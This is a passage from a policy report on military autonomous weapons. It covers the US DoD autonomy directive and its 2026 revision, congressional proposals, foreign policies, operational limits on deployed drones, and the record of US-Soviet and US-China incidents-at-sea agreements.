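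*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, also cited advances in technology and changes in the security environment as reasons for the update. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thought the Pentagon wanted to make it easier for new weapons to advance by clarifying the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. These views are compatible, because a clear procedure helps developers know what to prepare but need not make the standard stricter.

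### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year after that, whereas the 2012 edition had lasted a decade.

The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which has two aims that may conflict. Agencies must speed up their use of AI by eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and they must test AI systems rigorously to make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when necessary. A drone that has lost contact with its operator would have trouble meeting that definition, so officials who took it literally might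 make the directive stricter. Officials could also keep the existing tests and shorten only the approvals, or shorten both.

Nobody outside the government seems to know which they have chosen. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets out next steps for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, including issuing guidance to the whole force by December 4 and choosing a commander by January 7, but Vincent's report on the memo does not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a published directive might not contain all the new rules.

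The best argument for speed is that waiting is also risky. Russia is learning from every drone it uses in Ukraine, as CSIS points out, and American troops may face such drones before they have comparable weapons. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," and they want the military to experiment with autonomy in its own exercises, where it can study how the machines fail. But the current directive does not count exercises as fielding, so the Pentagon could do much of this without dropping the final review.

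They also want the directive to cover more than drones and munitions. They think a command program that selects a target and orders a simple drone to hit it should count as an autonomous weapon, because the program makes the important decision. This would extend the safeguards to software that could direct hundreds of drones at once, but it would also give reviewers much more work, which may make it harder for officials to speed up the process.

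Speed is easiest to justify in defense against drones. In October, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." A further memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many supervised counter-drone weapons would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway, so their delays may come more from ordinary purchasing rules than from the directive.

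### Questions from Congress

One week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asked for answers by June 26. He wanted to know:

1. how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on AI recommendations
2. whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces
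3. how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting friends or civilians
4. what safeguards would protect civilians in host countries
5. whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often
6. which staff were working on civilian harm, and whether the group that buys autonomous weapons had any

Gallego's questions about manipulation are especially relevant to accidental clashes, because an adversary who knows how to fool a hastily fielded weapon could deliberately cause an accident and let the United States take the blame. But he did not ask about a weapon that fires on a rival's forces by mistake. The senator was worried about bases abroad, and his letter is mostly about American troops, allies and their civilians.

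There is no public record of a reply from the Pentagon, though Hegseth may have answered privately. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law. It finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. The bill would make the existing review a legal requirement, so a future defense secretary could not abolish the review just by issuing a new directive.

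The committee also tried to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control. They would also have to send their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Read literally, the supervision clause seems stricter than the directive, because a munition searching for targets while enemy jamming cuts its communications has no supervisor. How strict the clause is would depend on whether "allow" means that supervision must always be possible or only that the design includes it.

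The bill would create a repository of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The office of operational testing would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which may leave it unable to afford the required tests.

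These provisions closely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft. Other Democrats offered separate bills, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The House took a looser approach. A subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order the Pentagon to revise its own policies, including the directive. The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" after changes. They would apply to weapons and to AI that recommends or influences attacks. A separate section would set up a program for reporting AI incidents.

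It is still unclear which of these provisions will survive. The defense bill was under negotiation in July, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Senate version also permits a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. On November 30, Pentagon officials were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for their new command, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

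### What other countries have published

Britain has published more about its requirements than most countries. In a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 rulebook for military AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for the technology and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. But the rulebook covers AI of every kind, from logistics software to weapons, so it is less specific than the US directive about what an autonomous weapon must pass. Britain also conducts legal reviews of new weapons, but does not normally publish them.

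France takes a stricter position than the United States, but on a smaller group of weapons. In 2021 its defense ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems that could change their own rules of operation and act without any human assessment of the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomy, subject to conditions such as human command and trained operators. A Harpy follows fixed rules, so it may well fall outside the French definition while counting as autonomous under the American one. The committee's opinion is advisory, and France does not seem to have published a detailed approval procedure for autonomous weapons.

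China has told other governments which autonomous weapons it opposes, but not how it approves its own. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, it called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they are lethal, operate without human control for their entire mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon with all five features, and an armed drone with an off switch would not fit the description. The paper therefore gives the US Navy little information about the drones it is likely to meet near Taiwan. China has no known public equivalent of the US directive, and it is not clear who in its military must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests the weapon must pass.

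In 2022, Russia's Ministry of Defense adopted a concept for weapons that use AI, which it later shared at the Geneva talks. The concept sets out general principles, including human responsibility for such weapons, but no public document explains which officials must approve a weapon or what evidence they need. CSIS describes Russia as free of the "ethical or regulatory limits the West has." That could be right, but from outside it is hard to tell a military with no approval rules from one that keeps them secret. Outsiders may learn more about Russian practice from the chips that Ukrainian investigators recovered from unexploded drones than from any official statement.

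These documents also define autonomous weapons differently, so two governments could both promise never to field "fully autonomous" weapons and still deploy drones that the US directive calls autonomous.

### Can one country's approvals reassure another?

A careful approval process can prevent accidents even if rivals don't trust it. If reviewers send back a drone that mistakes fishing boats for warships, a rival's sailors are safer even if they never learn of the review. The US directive helps prevent clashes mainly by keeping faulty weapons like this from being fielded.

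Reassuring the rival is harder because the reviews are largely private. Chinese officials can read the directive, but they can't see which weapons have been reviewed under it. Pentagon officials have repeatedly refused to discuss when any particular weapon has been or will be reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2023). An outsider therefore can't tell whether the reviewers have rejected many weapons or none.

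An invented calculation shows how much published rules might help. Suppose that a rival initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that American reviews are thorough. A country with thorough reviews would certainly publish its rules, and a country with careless ones would do so 80 percent of the time, because publishing is cheap and looks good. After seeing the rules, the rival should put the chance that the reviews are thorough at

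0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent. Publishing has barely changed its mind.

Suppose the country also reports every year how many weapons it reviewed, rejected or sent back. A country with thorough reviews might publish such a report 60 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent, since a careless country would have few rejections to show and might be caught inventing some. The rival's estimate that the reviews are thorough then rises to about 79 percent. Evidence reassures a rival only to the extent that a careless country would find it hard to produce. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress could supply some of this evidence if it released unclassified versions, because misleading Congress is risky for officials.

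Even a rival who was sure that the reviews were thorough would still worry, because the reviews are meant to ensure that weapons do what American commanders want, and in a dispute over territory that may be what the rival fears. The rival also cannot know which settings are in use. Commanders are supposed to get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would need the senior review, but a Chinese captain watching an American drone cannot check whether they did, or whether a waiver recently suspended the review.

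Yearly revisions would make the rules harder for a rival to rely on, although technology is changing quickly enough to justify them. The delay in publishing the 2026 version adds to the problem. If Chinese officials assume that the Americans have removed safeguards, they may feel more pressure to cut their own tests, even if the new text is as strict as the old one.

The process could be more persuasive after an accident. Suppose an American drone sinks a Chinese patrol boat. If the United States could show that it had approved the drone only for waters 200 kilometers away, and produce a record of the navigation fault that took it off course, that would be better evidence of an accident than an apology by phone. The record-keeping in the Senate bill would help provide this evidence, if the Pentagon were willing to share some of the data with China within hours. The Pentagon would have to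 decide in advance what it could release, because a record of how the drone selects targets could help an enemy fool it.

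## What limits can be set on a weapon once it is deployed?

Testing and approval will miss some faults, so commanders need ways to contain the damage when a weapon goes wrong on patrol. They can, for example, cap the number of shots it fires or give a person the power to veto an attack. Almost all these limits make the weapon less useful in a real battle.

### One fault in twenty drones

In his 2016 paper, Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon can do before people regain control, and compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose location the crew already knows or suspects. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours. If the sensor mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 33 times as long as the HARM to find one, and a larger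 area to search. A Harpy can destroy only one radar, but a reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could attack several wrong targets during a flight of 8 to 24 hours.

Identical software makes this worse, because every copy has the same fault. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers aboard eight aircraft shut down as the planes crossed the International Date Line, a problem that testing had not revealed. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

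An invented example shows how the numbers grow. Suppose that a faulty drone fires once every 10 seconds and its operators need two minutes to intervene. It fires 12 shots. If 20 drones have the same fault and meet the same conditions, they fire 240. If each drone may fire only four times, the total falls to 80:

shots = number of drones × the smaller of (shot limit) and (time to intervene ÷ time between shots)

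20 × 4 = 80

| Precaution | Shots before operators regain control |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Operators intervene in one minute | 120 |
| Four shots per drone | 80 |
| Four shots per drone, and operators intervene in one minute | 80 |
| Half the drones run different software without the fault | 120 |
| Half run different software, and each drone has four shots | 40 |

Faster operators do not improve on the four-shot limit here, because the drones fire all four shots within 40 seconds. Different software helps, but the navy has to develop and test two programs instead of one. If engineers train both programs on the same images, the programs may share some mistakes.

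### Limits that work without a radio

A weapon can enforce some limits by itself, even when jamming has cut it off from its operators. The 2012 edition of the US directive required only a time limit, and the 2023 edition added a geographic one. Scharre explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon therefore cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could still choose a very large area and a very long time.

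To enforce an area limit, the weapon's computer compares its position with a permitted zone and holds fire outside it. C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, uses moving zones in a similar way, with a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. Area limits depend on good navigation. False GPS signals could lead a drone into a rival's waters while its computer still placed it inside the zone, so a careful navy would leave a wide margin. In combat, an enemy who learns where the zone ends can also shelter just beyond it.

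A time limit is more robust because it needs only a clock. In the earlier ceasefire example, a munition destroyed a radar four hours after launch. If its permission to attack had expired after three hours, it would not have attacked the radar. But the enemy could keep its radars off until the three hours had passed. To threaten them for the full six hours that a munition can fly, the attacker would have to launch twice as many munitions.

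Commanders can also restrict the types of target a weapon may attack. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that a rule against attacking crewed craft would do a lot to prevent escalation, though the enemy could then protect its drones by making them look crewed. Scharre thinks weapons that select people as targets are especially hard to justify. Soldiers on foot move slowly, so a defender loses little by waiting for human approval, and these weapons pose a greater danger to civilians. But a limit on target types fails if the software can't tell the types apart, for example if a drone classifies a crewed patrol boat as uncrewed.

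A limit on shots works whatever the fault is, but it leaves the weapon weak against a large attack. If six armed boats attack a drone that may fire four times, at least two get through, and an enemy who knows the limit can send four cheap decoys first. Operators could solve this by granting more shots if the radio still works.

### A person who can stop the weapon

Under the US directive, the operators of a supervised weapon should be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." Their ability to do so depends on how much time they have.

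To prevent the first mistaken shot, the weapon has to report its target and wait for a veto. If it waits 10 seconds, a missile approaching at 300 meters per second comes three kilometers closer, but a boat moving at 15 meters per second comes only 150 meters closer. A navy can accept this delay much more easily against boats than against missiles. Scharre argues that since a modern missile steers itself, a person only has to authorize the target, which may take little time. C-RAM's operators do this for every incoming shell. But at least 30 countries have defenses with a mode that fires without waiting for approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm the crew.

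Operators also have to understand what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they reacted to a cooling failure within seconds but took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 realized within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

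Stopping a weapon is simpler than saving a reactor, because an operator who suspects a fault can order a ceasefire without finding the cause. But if the operator's ship really is under attack, a ceasefire may get the crew killed, so the operator still has to judge whether the threat is real, perhaps in less than a minute. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds to decide, a human partner added nothing to a computer's play and could make it worse. He expected the same to become true at longer time limits as computers improved.

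Supervising many weapons at once is harder still, because a person who has two minutes to check 20 drones can give each of them only six seconds. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that militaries will probably move toward swarms of drones that coordinate with each other, though perhaps over several decades.

The other difficulty is how far operators trust the software. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a United Nations research paper on AI systems that advise commanders, describes two opposite errors. People may accept a computer's conclusion without question, which researchers call automation bias, or reject it just because it came from a computer. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust the software, and they made the first error. An operator who makes the second error may veto a shot that would have saved the ship.

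A supervisor prevents fewer mistaken shots if they trust the software too readily. In the earlier example of 5,000 encounters a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year was 39 percent without a supervisor. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten bad shots reduces this to about 5 percent, while one who nearly always believes the software, and catches only one in ten, reduces it to 36 percent. A human is supervising the weapon in both cases. Scharre therefore wants training that makes operators exercise judgment, since otherwise the human is in the loop "in name only."

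Supervision works best when the operator can physically reach the weapon. A ship's crew can disable a gun on its deck by hand, and their controls run through cables that an enemy cannot jam. A remote operator has only software and a radio link, and a hacker who makes the weapon fire may also block the order to stop. In 2023 the Pentagon nevertheless stopped requiring people to be near supervised weapons. Scharre notes that it can now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

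### When the link fails

A remotely supervised weapon becomes unsupervised if it loses contact and keeps fighting. Scharre describes three ways to program it for a loss of contact. All three still allow it to attack targets that a person approved before the link failed.

| Setting | Attacks new targets | Uses lethal force to defend itself | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | No | No, but may jam an attacker | An enemy can destroy it easily |
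| Fail-dangerous | No | Yes, within limits | A false alarm can lead to a deadly shot |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | A radio failure removes human control just when nobody can correct a mistake |

The navy also has to decide where the drone goes. If it returns to base, it leaves the contested area, but an enemy could then clear a strait of drones just by jamming them. If it circles, it can resume its mission when the signal returns, but in the meantime it uses fuel near the rival's ships, whose crews may wonder what it is doing. Disarming the drone removes most of the danger to those crews but makes the drone easier to capture.

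The 2012 edition of the US directive partly addressed this problem by prohibiting semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from starting to choose their own targets when communications failed. The Department of Defense dropped that clause in 2023. The effect may be small, because a weapon designed to make this switch would still have an autonomous mode and would usually need the senior review. The exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft is more concerning, because nobody is supervising if jamming cuts the link, and the directive does not specify whether the weapon must then hold its fire.

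Militaries may have more choices than these settings suggest. Scharre points out that radio links that resist jamming can still work over short distances, so a crew farther back could approve targets for drones ahead of it. This protects human control but puts people closer to the fighting. He thinks limited self-defense may be justified when even that link fails, but doubts that militaries need drones that search for new targets. He also rejects cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance from a USB drive, and the operators would then have no way to regain control.

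### Recall and self-disabling

A recall order works only if it reaches the weapon. CNAS uses the Battle of New Orleans to illustrate what could happen with machines that nobody can contact. British and American troops fought the battle in January 1815, two weeks after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest built-in switches that make a system return to base, abandon its mission or shut down. Simple rules could trigger the switches automatically, so they would not depend on someone's judgment in a stressful moment. But the system has to detect that something is wrong, which is easy when a drone's camera stops working and much harder when the camera works but the software has mistaken a fishing boat's crane for a gun. The researchers therefore want people to be able to use the switches too.

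A navy could also design its drones to stay armed only while they receive a coded signal at least every ten minutes. A commander could then disarm them all by ending the signal. In the ceasefire example, the munition would have been disarmed long before it found the radar. The drawback is that an enemy could also disarm all the drones by jamming the signal. That might be acceptable on a peacetime patrol, where the main aim is to avoid an incident, but few commanders would accept it in a war.

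After an accident, the military may need to withdraw every weapon that runs the same software. Persi Paoli and colleagues compare this to a car recall, in which nobody may use the car until the manufacturer has fixed it. Withdrawing them all is the surest way to stop a shared fault from causing a second accident. But it could ground all of a navy's drones during a crisis, which gives commanders a strong incentive to call the first accident a fluke.

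### Automatic pauses

After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced more circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Markets triggered more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015. Smaller crashes still happened, but the pauses give people time to look at what is going on.

A weapon could have a similar pause. If each of the 20 faulty drones waited two minutes between shots, they would fire 20 shots instead of 240 before their operators regained control. In a real attack, though, each drone would fire only once every two minutes instead of every 10 seconds.

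The navy might therefore want the pause to apply only when something looks wrong, such as when many drones open fire at once. But they would also do this if an enemy launched a large attack. The software would have to tell a shared fault from a massed assault, which is roughly the judgment it has just failed to make. A person who approves each shot does the same job better. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because one mistake cannot lead automatically to the next.

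A navy can pause only its own weapons, so a rival could keep firing during the pause. Pausing is therefore safest in peacetime, when most sudden bursts of fire would be mistakes and a nearby human crew can take over if one is deliberate.

### Shooting second

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre imagine a country announcing that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. If every country did this and followed the shoot-second rule, firing only in response to fire, no machine would start a fight. They compare the announcement to a driver announcing which side of the road he will use, because other drivers who want to avoid a crash have good reason to do the same.

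The rule sounds simple, but programmers would have to define "fired upon."

| What triggers a reply | Possible false alarms | Problem with waiting for it |
|---|---|---|
| A targeting radar locks on | A nervous or curious crew | None, but the drone may in effect shoot first |
| Sensors detect an approaching missile or shell | Glare, a warning shot, a shot aimed at something else | Only seconds remain to reply |
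| Something hits the drone | A collision or an engine explosion | The drone may no longer be able to reply |

Even a drone that has certainly been hit may not be able to identify the attacker. In a crowded strait, a third party could fire at it from behind a rival's boat and cause it to shoot at that boat. Some hostile acts involve no firing. A rival could push a drone aside, catch it in a net, or dump fuel on it, as Russian pilots did over the Black Sea. If the rule ignores such acts, the rival can repeat them at little risk, but if it treats them as attacks, a careless maneuver could bring a lethal response.

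Two drones with this rule and perfect sensors would never fight. But suppose each drone wrongly detects an attack in one encounter out of 20,000. In about one encounter in 10,000, one drone then fires by mistake, and the other correctly detects the shot and fires back. With 5,000 encounters a year, the annual chance of at least one exchange of fire is again 39 percent. The rule removes aggression and most programming mistakes as causes of a first shot, but errors in detecting attacks can still start a fight.

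The dispute afterward would be unusually hard to settle, because the first drone would have recorded an incoming attack and the second an unprovoked shot. Each government could honestly tell its public that the other side had fired first.

One way to make the rule safer would be to require a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. If the second sensor repeated only one in 100 of the first sensor's mistakes, the yearly chance of an exchange would fall from 39 percent to about half a percent. This assumes that the same glare or fog does not cause both sensors to err. The extra check would also miss some real attacks.

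The navy could also allow each drone to fire back only once per encounter. Two drones firing at each other would then stop after two shots, instead of continuing until they ran out of ammunition. But the navy has to decide whether an attack on one drone counts as an attack on the drones around it. If 20 drones may all fire back when one is attacked, one false alarm could produce 20 shots.

Perhaps the most useful change is to let the drone shoot down an approaching missile automatically but require a person's approval to retaliate against the ship that launched it. A false alarm would then usually waste an interceptor instead of sinking a boat. Some danger would remain, since a rival might mistake the interceptor for an attack, as in Puscas's example of the air-defense system confused by glare.

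These limits give the enemy the first shot. That may be unacceptable for a fleet of crewed warships, because a surprise salvo can decide a battle. A navy can accept it more easily for a cheap, uncrewed drone. However, the promise to fire back may not deter anyone. If the first shot destroys the drone 80 percent of the time, an attacker faces return fire from it only 20 percent of the time. Other ships could fire back instead, and if they have crews, someone can first ask whether the attack was a mistake.

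The rule also becomes less attractive as war approaches. A commander who expects a missile attack within hours has a strong reason to switch the rule off, and a rival who suspects this has less reason to wait for the first shot.

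## How well have earlier agreements kept rival ships and aircraft apart?

Shared rules are harder to arrange than limits a military sets for itself, because each side has to believe that the other will also hold back. Rival navies have sometimes agreed on such rules, most successfully in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. People made the decisions in nearly all the encounters such agreements have covered, so the record is good evidence about rival governments and their officers, but only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

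### Collisions in the 1960s

By the mid-1960s, American and Soviet crews were routinely harassing each other. Captains steered at each other to see who would turn away first. Pilots flew low over the other side's decks, and sailors aimed weapons at passing ships or shone searchlights into their bridges. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes two of the worst cases. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker as it tried to keep them from disrupting an aircraft carrier's flights. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over another American carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard.

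The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason the Soviets accepted. A Soviet exercise in 1970 had involved more than 200 ships, and a collision could have drawn in others before either government could react. A Soviet interpreter said privately that Soviet naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the skill or maturity to operate near the Americans. Soviet ships and aircraft had also begun to spy on American forces much as the Americans spied on theirs, so both sides had crews to protect. Relations were improving as well.

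### What the 1972 agreement requires

According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. They added rules for warships to the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. Ships operating in the same area must stay well clear of each other. A ship watching another must not endanger it, and nobody may get in the way of a carrier launching or landing aircraft. Captains must use recognized signals to show what they are about to do. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft cautiously and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

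Each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

The negotiators left out some of the hardest questions. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused and the Soviets gave way. The agreement doesn't cover submarines, and it doesn't limit where a fleet may sail or how many ships it may have. Both navies therefore gave up mainly dangerous stunts and could keep doing nearly everything they considered useful, including spying on each other.

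After an incident, the navies contact each other through the naval attachés at their embassies, and they meet every year to review the incidents. In *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control*, Griffiths summarizes the historian David Winkler's explanation of why these meetings worked. Officers led the delegations, with diplomats and lawyers only as advisers. Each side sent the details of its complaints well in advance, so the other had time to investigate, and some cases were settled before anyone traveled. The officers could bring photographs, videotapes and ship's logs. The host paid all the visitors' costs, which kept the atmosphere friendly.

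The meetings were also private, which probably made it easier for officers to admit violations. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who attended two of them in the 1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement. The admiral said the pilot would be punished.

### How much did it help?

Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, who cites an article by a retired American admiral. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article. CNAS cites his finding that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop.

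In the earlier invented example of armed drones from two navies, a 60 percent fall in encounters would cut the yearly chance of at least one mistaken shot from 39 percent to about 18 percent.

The fall in incidents from 100 to 40 is too large to be chance, but the agreement may not have caused all of it. The two governments signed it at a summit in Moscow along with nearly a dozen others, including the first limits on nuclear missiles. With relations improving, they might have told their captains to behave better anyway. Redden and Saunders report that incidents also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement, partly because the Americans had complained. Incidents rose again in 1970, so a count taken two years after signing is too early to show whether the improvement was lasting or another temporary dip.

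The years when relations were bad are more informative. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. But the agreement did not stop harassment when relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the invasion, the US Navy sent a ship, the Harlan County, to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six violations around it in eight days and two more incidents later that month.

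The IncSea agreement did give the Americans somewhere to complain. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then treat the agreement as broken, and that the meeting existed to deal with violations. The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1985, after an American officer was killed in East Germany, Washington delayed the meeting by six months but did not cancel it.

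John Lehman, who was Navy secretary under President Reagan, gave perhaps the best evidence that the meetings changed behavior. He said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a recurring type of harassment, "those practices stopped." The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had a stake in his navy's success, but his administration was deeply hostile to the Soviet Union and had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of an agreement with it.

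The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* is more skeptical, arguing that both governments wanted to reduce incidents only in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their rivalry without easing it. This is compatible with Lehman's account, because the agreement was meant to stop ships from colliding and could do so while the rivalry continued. Better relations probably explain why the two sides signed, and account for some of the early fall in incidents, but they cannot easily explain why the improvement lasted into the early 1980s.

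### The Black Sea, 1988

On February 12, 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Caron and Yorktown off Crimea. The Americans had sailed into waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to show that foreign warships could cross them without permission, which the Soviet Union denied.

The 1972 agreement probably did not apply to this collision, because it covers the high seas and the ships were in coastal waters, though CNAS counts the collision as a violation. Each government knew what the other was doing and wanted to make a legal point, so the collision was not a misunderstanding either. The two sides settled the matter in September 1989 with a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage through a territorial sea without giving notice or getting permission. The Soviet Union could agree to this because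 it now had a global navy and also benefited from free passage.

The yearly meetings have been less regular since the Cold War, but the American and Russian navies still met in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). By then Russian jets were again making very close passes. In February 2017 one flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Moss, a Naval War College historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, points out that American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and that a fast, low pass can look hostile. He thinks it may be time to agree on the fixed distances that the Americans rejected in 1972. Russian officials have suggested the same.

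### The United States and China

The United States and China have signed more agreements about encounters at sea than Washington and Moscow had in 1972, with poorer results.

| | Detailed rules for encounters | Signals | Regular meetings | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US-Soviet agreement, 1972** | Yes | Yes | Yearly, between navies | The two governments |
| **US-China agreement, 1998** | No | No | Yearly at first, now twice a year | The two defense ministries |
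| **Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014** | Yes, but voluntary | Yes | None to settle disputes | 21 Pacific navies |
| **US-China memorandum, 2014, extended in 2015** | Yes | Uses those in the Code | Uses the 1998 meetings | The two defense ministries |

The 1998 agreement between the United States and China mainly set up talks. American officials kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because the phrase sounded too much like the Cold War. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the EP-3's 24 American crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) concludes that the agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent or resolve this incident. Pedrozo, who worked on the negotiations, complains that Chinese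 officials used the talks to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan.

The 2014 Code filled in much of what was missing. It advises captains to keep a safe distance, avoid simulated attacks and talk by radio, and supplies a shared list of signals and phrases. The two defense ministries adopted similar rules for ships in a memorandum that November and added rules for aircraft ten months later.

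Dangerous encounters continued despite the agreements. American and Chinese warships nearly collided in the South China Sea in 2018, and in June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of the American destroyer Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. The Center for Maritime Strategy calls this ironic, since President Xi Jinping had once championed an agreement to prevent such incidents. Later in 2023, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American B-52 bomber.

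The main problem is deliberate harassment rather than vague rules. Redden and Saunders point out that the American and Chinese navies behaved professionally toward each other while fighting piracy in the Gulf of Aden. The trouble came near China's coast, in the zone up to 200 nautical miles out where a country controls fishing and other resources. Washington says that foreign militaries may spy there, but Beijing disagrees. Chinese crews therefore harass American ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier and persuade the Americans to stop. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared about national security more. Agreements to prevent accidents are of little use against such harassment, because it is meant to make the Americans fear an accident.

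Some of the harassment also comes from vessels that naval agreements do not cover. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship. Two cargo ships, which a rule for warships would not have covered, tried to snag its underwater cable and then stopped in front of the American ship. The one Chinese navy ship present did not take part directly.

Publicity makes it harder to back down. The United States and China now both release videos of bad behavior, and according to the Naval Institute article, a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to a pilot's mistake once people around the world have seen it. The article also describes how China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their defense ministry to break off talks, usually because of something Washington did about Taiwan. Talks with Beijing tend to stop when they are most needed, whereas the talks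 with Moscow continued even after the invasion of Afghanistan.

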